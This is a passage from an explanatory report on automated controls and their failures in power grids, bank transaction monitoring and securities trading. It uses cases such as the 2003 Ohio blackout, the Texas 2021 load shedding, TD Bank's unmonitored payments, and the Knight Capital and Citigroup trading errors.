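The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main one at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, so they assumed they had fixed the fault. They didn't check with the operators, who were receiving no alarms. By then FirstEnergy had lost the first of three major lines, at 15:05. The operators learned of the fault at 15:42 but decided against restarting the whole control system, because the grid was in such poor condition that they didn't want to lose their remaining tools.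 The failures spread beyond Ohio soon after 16:00.

Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off part of its own system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. A working alarm, or a test message every few minutes to show that alarms were getting through, might have been enough to prevent it. A newer alarm assistant that only summarises incoming alarms would need the same test, because it would have had nothing to summarise that afternoon. In Spain, by contrast, even a better-informed operator would probably have been too slow in the final minute.

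### Texas, 2021: who stays connected

In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of power for days. An average of 34,000 MW of generation, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was out of service for over two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC. To prevent a collapse, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. People ordered these cuts, but the customers to be spared had been listed beforehand.

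Those lists left most of the gas production and processing facilities that investigators surveyed unprotected from load shedding, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). When utilities cut power to these facilities, less gas reached gas-fired power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage that the cuts were supposed to relieve.

This loop worsened the crisis but did not start it. The main cause was frozen equipment at power plants. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% were already having problems by 14 February, the day before ERCOT began ordering cuts. Later in 2021, Texas passed a law requiring regulators to designate critical gas facilities so that utilities can keep them connected.

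A list of customers whose power must not be cut sets a moral limit as well as a technical one, because it determines who is harmed. Suppose a town needs 100 MW and can get only 70 MW. If 40 MW of its demand is protected, the other 60 MW must absorb the 30 MW cut, so each unprotected customer is without power half the time. Protecting another 5 MW hospital raises that to 30/55, or about 55%. Protecting a 5 MW gas facility instead might keep 10 MW of generation running, which would shrink the cut to 20 MW and leave unprotected customers without power about 36% of the time.

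An engineer can therefore show that sparing the gas facility helps almost everyone. But sparing the hospital keeps other people cold for longer, so someone has to judge that this is worth it. The same is true of sparing a care home or a person who depends on an electric breathing machine at home. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes lost power or water, though some of those losses may have come from storm damage and not from any list. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* found that the storm and the managed outage affected Houston-area neighbourhoods unequally.

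### How many people died

Official counts usually include only deaths with an obvious link to the blackout. Spain reported seven deaths from the 2025 blackout and Portugal reported one. Four of the eight involved makeshift light, heat or power, which can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. To account for less obvious deaths, researchers estimate how many people would normally have died on the days of a blackout and subtract that from the number who did.

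*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 additional deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these deaths. The study found no clear increase in Portugal. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 additional deaths in Spain, but its interval of −35 to 330 includes the possibility of no increase.

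Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate falls to 72 excess deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, or including the later, unaffected days may have hidden a real effect. The blackout probably killed many more people than the official eight, but the evidence doesn't establish how many or how much longer they would have lived.

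Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that the 2003 blackout led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. The blackout extended far beyond the city, so its total death toll could be higher.

More than 200 people died because of the Texas storm, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. That figure covers the whole storm, so it isn't a count of deaths from the power cuts. The nursing home study comes closer to measuring those deaths, but it combined homes that lost power with homes that lost water. Their death rate was 0.13 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.23. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather may have kept the Spanish death toll down.

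### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Automatic protection on the customers' side can also disturb a grid. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips, and data centres took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid almost at once. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that data centres have battery systems and protective controls that can switch to backup power during a short disturbance. This keeps the computers running, but the sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. The Virginia grid coped. As with the Spanish plants, each owner had a good reason for its settings, and the danger came from many data centres reacting to the same dips.

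Planning studies had not predicted losses like these, according to NERC (2026). In September 2025, NERC recommended that grid companies improve how they study and connect large customers. The companies' responses showed that many had no specific procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) says this was only the third in NERC's 58-year history. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the problem is urgent because the drops happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

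The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. They should collect data centres' protection settings, simulate the sudden loss of several sites, and adjust their own equipment so that an ordinary fault does not cause such a loss. They should test new sites at 10% above and 10% below normal voltage where possible, install recorders, and set up direct communication with the sites' operators. They should repeat their studies when a site changes use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

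Companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026, but NERC cannot fine them for not taking the actions. The alert went only to grid companies, and NERC was still working to register data centres, starting with sites that draw at least 20 MW.

### Binding standards and voluntary recommendations

North America's grid rules were voluntary in 2003. The task force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress did so for the United States in 2005. NERC now writes the standards, FERC approves them, and companies that break them can face fines. Writing a standard takes a long time, however. NERC plans to put the first data-centre standards to its board in December 2026, according to *NERC Large Load Actions*, a presentation by its chief engineer (Lauby, 2026). If FERC approves them, they could take effect in 2027, according to E&E News' *AI boom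 sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. That would be about three years after the Virginia incident.

Binding EU regulations also cover how operators run the grid, what generators must withstand, and how countries defend and restart their systems. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the legal duty to investigate severe incidents. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel that investigated the Iberian blackout, although Spain's and Portugal's own operators and regulators also had members on it. The panel had no power to assign liability. It also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, and some was still missing when it published its first report in October 2025.

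The voltage surge that brought down the grid did not count as a violation on the official incident scale, although the blackout itself received the highest rating. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

The panel's main recommendations address the failures in turn:

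- Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage wherever possible and stop using a fixed ratio.
- Grid operators should automate their shunt reactors.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV.
- Grid operators should check that plants' relay settings match the requirements, and investigate unexpected disconnections even on ordinary days.
- Small solar systems should stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.
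- Emergency plans should deal with fast voltage rises, and load shedding should avoid cutting off neighbourhoods that are exporting solar power.

Several of these call for more automation, which is reasonable where manual control was too slow. But a reactor that switches automatically needs a threshold and a delay, which engineers will have to coordinate with the relays around it.

Spain made one of the changes before the panel recommended it. On 12 June 2025, the authorities revised an operating procedure to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. The grid operator had asked for new rules before the blackout but was still waiting for approval when it happened. The revision permits plants to help control voltage, but it is only a first step towards having most of them do so.

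The other recommendations are "voluntary in nature", Power Magazine reports, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. Experience suggests that this lack of enforcement matters. After Spain and Portugal briefly separated from the European grid in July 2021, ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) called it essential to stop generators on local networks from disconnecting, but they disconnected again in 2025. The panel also found causes so similar to those of a 2024 blackout in southeastern Europe that it amended two recommendations from that investigation instead of writing new ones.

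None of these recommendations concerns learned models, and NERC's alert covers AI only as a source of demand. Many grid standards apply to results, so an operator must meet NERC's limits on area control error whatever software it uses. A bad model can therefore be caught once it has caused a measurable imbalance, but the limits don't require anyone to test the model beforehand or record its inputs, although the EU's AI Act classes some AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. The Iberian investigators could identify wrongly set relays by comparing each threshold with a written requirement. A learned model that recommended how much reserve to keep would have no single threshold to compare, so investigators would need a record of its forecasts and the data behind them.

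## Software that flags suspicious payments

Banks use machine-learning models to search their customers' payments for signs of crime, a practice called transaction monitoring. Its main targets are fraud and money laundering, the movement of criminal proceeds through accounts and companies to hide where the money came from. Much of the software is advisory, because an analyst reads each alert before the bank reports anyone. Some of it blocks payments or turns away new customers automatically.

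### From a payment to a closed account

Suppose a plumber usually receives about $4,000 a month. One morning he receives $30,000 for his old boat, and that afternoon he sends the money to a dealer he has never paid before. The bank already has a profile of him, with his identity, trade, usual income and risk rating.

Rules written in advance check the payment for known warning signs. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* gives examples from US government guidance: a customer adds a new payee and soon makes a large transfer to it, several accounts share identifying details, or someone logs in to one account from places far apart. The plumber's payment fits the first example.

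A machine-learning model then produces a score. Developers train it on past transactions, customer profiles and cases the bank previously judged suspicious, according to *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA. The score rises when money passes quickly through an account or when a customer's behaviour changes suddenly. The plumber's boat sale raises it for both reasons.

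If the payment breaks a rule or the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. An analyst reviews the plumber's history and may ask him for a receipt. If the analyst still suspects a crime, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. A report does not oblige the bank to close the account, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that banks sometimes do so after filing too many reports on a customer. An honest customer can therefore lose his account after a run of false alarms, before any police officer has looked at the case.

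### What banks have automated

In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks with large operations in the city to study the use of AI in monitoring. By June 2026 most of the city's banks reported using AI in risk or compliance work, mainly to save time. The software sorts alerts by priority, summarises cases and drafts narratives. Only a few banks said their tools supported decisions, and even fewer used autonomous agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, to detect crime. One regional bank was still testing an agent that writes investigation reports.

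Language models in Hong Kong therefore mostly prepare material for a human analyst, but they can still influence the outcome. If a summary leaves out the plumber's receipt, an analyst who reads only the summary will see $30,000 arriving and leaving without explanation.

Other software acts with less supervision. One large bank's software scores companies that apply for an account, then passes them, rejects them or refers them to a person. The bank can also freeze suspicious funds almost in real time. A digital bank compares photos from new customers with a library of suspicious faces and backgrounds, usually within three seconds. In one case, details such as similar furniture and a similar passing vehicle linked more than 200 accounts.

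One digital bank reports that its photo check raised detection of mule accounts, which criminals use to pass money along, by 30% and reduced monitoring alerts by 25%. A regulator published these figures in a report, but the banks supplied them.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Illicit payments are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank processes 10 million payments, of which 1 in 10,000 is illicit. Its software flags 90% of the illicit payments and 1% of the honest ones. It would then flag 900 illicit payments and about 100,000 honest ones.

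| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,890 alerts, 900, or 0.9%, concern an illicit payment. At ten minutes per alert, the analysts need about 16,800 hours to read all the alerts, roughly a year's work for nine people.

More generally, let b be the base rate, d the share of illicit payments that the software flags and f the share of honest payments that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is

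b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Because almost all payments are honest, the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how often the software flags honest payments. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could flag only about one honest payment in 11,000, instead of one in 100.

A global bank in the HKMA's report says that a machine-learning model cut its false alarms by 60%. The same cut in the worked example would leave about 40,000 false alarms, and 2.2% of alerts would be correct. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to review, but a flagged customer would still almost certainly be innocent.

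Under the threshold rule, acting on all 100,890 alerts makes sense only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible if acting on an alert takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but much harder to defend if it means freezing someone's money.

Banks can also use a second model to sort the alerts. Suppose it discards 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly discards 5% of the true alerts. Analysts then have 10,854 alerts to read, of which 7.9% are correct, but 45 more illicit payments get through. An agent that closes alerts by itself also saves analysts time but lets more illicit payments through, so a bank has to count both effects.

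### TD Bank and the payments nobody screened

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to related offences. From January 2018 to April 2024 it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The unmonitored payments included most cheques and every domestic transfer through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many American salaries and bill payments. From 2014 to 2022 the bank added no new patterns for the software to match, although it launched new products.

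Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties* reports that one network moved over $470 million and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The total laundered may be much higher, since the $670 million covers only the networks that prosecutors identified.

TD Bank's monitoring software never received some payments because managers had excluded them while holding to what the Department of Justice calls a "flat cost paradigm". ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about the monitoring. TD had also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). A more accurate model would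 not have fixed any of these problems, but a supervisor could have found the gap by comparing the payments the bank processed with those its software screened.

TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion, accept an independent monitor and keep the assets of its US banks below $434 billion.

Compliance staff at EagleBank, a much smaller American lender, did find the problem. They tried to close the accounts of favoured clients who were running a cheque fraud, but executives repeatedly overrode them, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). In June 2026 the bank agreed to pay about $9.7 million over conduct that began in 2008.

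### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Nobody knows how many honest customers lose their accounts to false alarms, and complaints give only a partial picture. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, received 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts between 2012 and August 2025, according to a Reuters review in Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). An analysis published by the Senate Banking Committee counted 451 complaints of improper closure against the financial technology company Chime, 114 against PayPal and Venmo, and 113 against Block, which owns Cash App. Hundreds of customers complained that they received no explanation.

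Many also said they had no warning and waited 30 to 60 days for their money, according to American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?*. A household with all its savings in one account could miss two rent payments in that time.

A complaint does not prove that the bank made a mistake, since some of these customers may have been committing fraud. Many honest customers, though, may never have complained. The HKMA's report contains a rare figure on how often a new model leads to account closures. At one bank, a machine-learning model rated 42% of customers as high risk when the old rules had rated them medium. The bank investigated 70% of these customers and dropped 40%, though it is unclear from the wording whether that means 40% of the whole group or of those investigated. The report presents this as a success but gives no figure for how many of the dropped customers turned out to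 be criminals.

Jack Mallers, head of the bitcoin payments company Strike, said a bank had abruptly closed his accounts over "concerning activity", according to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank. The phrase could refer to a software alert, an analyst's suspicion or a policy on cryptocurrency businesses.

Some politicians argue that banks have singled out conservatives. Losing an account over politics, religion or a lawful business has become known as debanking, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to look for it. Reuters found the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian" in only 35 of the 8,361 complaints, or 0.4%. That is little evidence of widespread political bias, but the word search could have missed cases. Customers who never learn why the bank closed their accounts can't give the reason, and a complaint that mentioned only a mosque would contain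 none of the four words.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the banks' own policies. In October 2026 it reported that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine of the largest national banks had policies that may have led them to restrict customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists coal, oil and gas exploration, and firearms among the affected sectors. The OCC's preliminary findings (2025) had also listed private prisons, which some banks avoided partly because of apparent "profiting from incarceration". The Comptroller called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination.

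The policies show that some lawful industries faced extra barriers. But people wrote them, so they are little evidence of whom monitoring software wrongly flags. To compare groups, a bank would have to calculate the share of honest customers flagged in each group. Complaint counts and policy documents contain neither of the numbers needed to calculate it. Banks could estimate both from their own alert records, at least for characteristics they already record, such as nationality.

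### Secrecy around suspicious activity reports

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, bars a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them or disclosing anything else that would reveal the report. Disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports, according to the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026).

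The rule makes sense for a drug trafficker's account, but if the bank has reported the plumber, he cannot correct a report he does not know exists. A banking expert quoted by The Dispatch compared the banks' position to being "under a gag order". Another told the magazine that the silence is one reason customers suspect political or religious bias.

The joint statement, issued on 2 September 2026, clarified that the secrecy is narrower than this. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that concerned it. It may also say that a restriction or closure could be related to suspected fraud, and ask where the money came from. The plumber's bank could tell him that the $30,000 transfer caused the problem and ask for proof of the boat sale, as long as it did not reveal that it had filed a report.

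The statement does not require banks to explain anything, as the law firm Sidley notes, so a bank that fears saying too much can still say nothing. It also does not create a right of appeal, whereas European data protection law gives people some rights concerning solely automated decisions.

Failing to ask customers about flagged payments can also make the software worse. If nobody asks the plumber for his receipt, the bank may wrongly record the boat sale as suspicious and later use that record to train another model.

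### Which models the guidance covers

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on testing banks' models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and put nothing specific in its place.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition has an odd result when applied to payment monitoring.

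| Part of the monitoring system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as flagging large transfers to new payees | No, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
| A learned risk score | Yes, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
| A language model that summarises cases or closes alerts | No, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI |

According to the footnote, the last exclusion exists because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", and a bank's general risk management should determine the controls on them. But if a bank replaces a learned alert-sorting model with a language-model agent, the guidance no longer covers alert sorting, even though a wrongly closed alert does the same harm as before. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management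 Guidance for Banks* (2026), and that may lead to further guidance.

SR 26-2 is also weak where it applies. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. Orrick reports that the industry found the old guidance too prescriptive in practice, especially for small banks. Lighter rules may let banks update their models faster when criminals change methods, but they also make it easier to skip tests.

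The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and discusses it as a risk to the bank, so wrongly closing an account would barely count as model risk if it cost the bank nothing.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is pressing banks to adopt AI, including generative AI, while holding their boards and senior managers responsible for the results. It wants banks to monitor their models for bias and drift (the loss of accuracy as conditions change) and to run scenario tests on them every year. It expects boards to demonstrate progress over 24 months. According to one report, more than half of financial institutions use AI in risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated systems for governing their models.

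### Penalties for misses and pressure over closures

Under a rule that the US regulator FinCEN proposed in April 2026, a bank with an established anti-money-laundering programme would face enforcement action only for "significant or systemic" failures in running it. Regulators would not second-guess reasonable decisions about where to spend money. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These rules could free analysts from trivial alerts. TD Bank's failure would surely still count as systemic. But its managers had also treated monitoring as a matter of cost, so the rules' effect depends heavily on which spending decisions regulators accept as reasonable.

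US rules that affect customer profiles are also changing. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it, which removed one way of finding out who controls a shell company. In November it proposed new rules for banks' customer checks. The FDIC (2026), the US deposit insurer, says these would give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

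FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, a record for a broker-dealer. The previous record, $80 million, had been set five months earlier.

Banks also face pressure over account closures. Rules adopted in 2026 bar several regulators from pushing banks to drop customers over their beliefs or over lawful but politically disfavoured business. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, examiners cannot get around the ban by presenting the same concerns as compliance problems. In June 2026, news outlets reported that federal prosecutors had subpoenaed several of the largest banks about customers allegedly dropped for political reasons.

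Fines for missing suspicious payments give banks a reason to set low thresholds for flagging them. The debanking measures give banks a reason to avoid some false alarms, but only those connected with a customer's beliefs or line of business, so they don't protect the plumber. Requiring banks to give all customers the facts behind an account closure, as far as the secrecy rules allow, would help both him and a gun dealer.

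A false alarm may also spread from one bank to another. FinCEN clarified in June 2026 that banks may share information with one another when they only suspect fraud. This can stop a criminal from moving to another bank, but it could also mean that an honest customer's next bank has already received a mistaken suspicion about him.

### The case for and against learned models

A fixed rule usually checks one payment or account at a time, and criminals who discover its threshold can stay below it. Learned models can combine many weak signs, and network analysis can connect accounts that look harmless separately. The global bank in the HKMA's report says its model found two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with fewer false alarms. The HKMA also argues that better models could help banks pick out risky customers instead of dropping whole categories of them. This may be the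 technology's greatest benefit to honest customers in those categories.

The training data is a serious weakness because a bank rarely learns whether someone it reported was a criminal. A model trained on past cases therefore learns partly what analysts used to find suspicious. If they distrusted small businesses that handle a lot of cash, the model may flag those businesses too. A score built from hundreds of inputs is also harder to explain to a customer than a written rule. The digital bank's photo check was only 65% to 70% accurate in early tests. Staff later improved it by labelling the suspicious part of each image, but it could still match honest neighbours with similarly furnished flats.

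Missed illicit payments are hard to count for any kind of system. In the worked example, 100 of the 9.9 million payments that the software did not flag are illicit. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged payments would contain an average of 0.1 illicit ones, so analysts would probably find none and learn little. They could also test the software by adding invented laundering patterns to test data, but this would cover only patterns they had already thought of.

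Running rules and a learned model side by side, as the regional bank in Hong Kong does, lets a bank estimate how many illicit payments both systems miss. Suppose investigators confirm 500 illicit payments flagged by the rules and 800 flagged by the model, with 400 on both lists. The model found 400 of the rules' 500, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all illicit payments, there were 1,000 in total, 100 more than the 900 the two systems found together. The estimate assumes that the model is as likely to catch a payment the rules missed as one they flagged. Launderers try to evade both systems, so the number missed by both is probably higher.

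## Automatic limits and halts in securities trading

Share trades are checked automatically at three points. A trading firm's software checks an order before sending it to an exchange. The exchange rejects trades at extreme prices and halts trading when prices move too far. Afterwards, firms and regulators search the records for signs of manipulation. This last check is advisory, because its alerts go to an investigator. Most of the earlier checks take effect before anyone could approve them.

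### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker must have controls designed to stop orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

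Firms can set a limit as a hard block, which a trader cannot override, or as a soft block, which triggers a warning the trader can dismiss.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls too far below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
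| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

If the index closes at 6,000, the thresholds for the next trading day are 5,580 (a 7% fall), 5,220 (13%) and 4,800 (20%). On 9 March 2020, the index reached the 7% threshold less than five minutes after trading began (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*).

Single stocks have their own limits under the limit up-limit down plan, which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. The official site of the LULD Plan gives the formula:

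price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage).

A stock can trade only within a set percentage of its reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the percentage is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, and it doubles for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. Before then, a large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $23.75, and those offers aren't all filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

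The 15 seconds help separate a passing error from a real shortage of buyers. The SEC's *White Papers* describe the aim as letting trading continue when a price move is temporary. Buyers may absorb a single badly placed sell order within seconds, but if nobody wants the stock even at $23.75, the halt gives people time to find out why.

Because the reference price moves, the bands catch sudden falls but not slow ones. A stock that drops by 1% a minute loses about 26% in half an hour without ever reaching a 5% band, because it stays only roughly 3% below its five-minute average. Allowing such a fall is reasonable if the company has announced terrible news, since the bands aren't meant to keep prices up.

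The plan applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., which matters more now that US exchanges are moving to trading 23 hours a day, five days a week. The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026) describes the move as partly a response to cryptocurrency and prediction markets. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that NYSE Arca was to start 23-hour trading on 6 December 2026, with temporary overnight protections and revised halt rules. EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports that those limits apply to the New York Stock Exchange's planned session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Wide limits cause fewer needless halts when few people are trading, but they also let a mistaken order trade much further from a sensible price.

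### Knight Capital and the limit that was never connected

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The program was meant to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to exchanges. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the signal reached that server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending orders, because it could no longer count the shares it had traded.

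The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares accumulated, but it hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

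Knight's staff had enough time to intervene but no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too.

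The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which couldn't reveal missing ones. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but didn't check whether other systems could send bad orders.

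### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had many more working controls on 2 May 2022, but a mistaken order still got through. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

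The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other boxes showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click. The warning about the basket's total value contained no figure, because the same data was missing. A final window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

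| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. That was about 0.3% of the mistaken order, but 24 times the intended one. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

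A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the company had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it, so the limit was out of date.

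Live monitoring did not help either. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders while its members were phoning other desks to ask why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the order.

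Within two weeks, Citigroup added the missing block and set it at $4 billion. A $3.9 billion basket, 67 times what the trader intended, would still pass, so the company also relies on tighter limits for each stock. It cut the maximum value of a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaking the PRA's rules on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

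### The halts of 24 August 2015

Exchange halts can also cause problems even when they work as designed. On 24 August 2015, American share prices plunged when the market opened, and the price bands set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single stock.

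Professional traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund costs $98 and the shares it holds are worth $100, they buy the fund and sell the shares. To do this they need to know what the shares are worth. But the New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to the SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said orderly trading in a fund requires a smoothly functioning market for its holdings.

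Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, although all those stocks opened on time.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds, of which 90 were halted at least once. In the first half hour of trading that day, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was on average seven times as wide as over the next five trading days. Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500. In the two that had no extreme price swings, the gap was about six times its usual width. The third was halted twice, and between the halts its gap reached more than 250 times its usual width.

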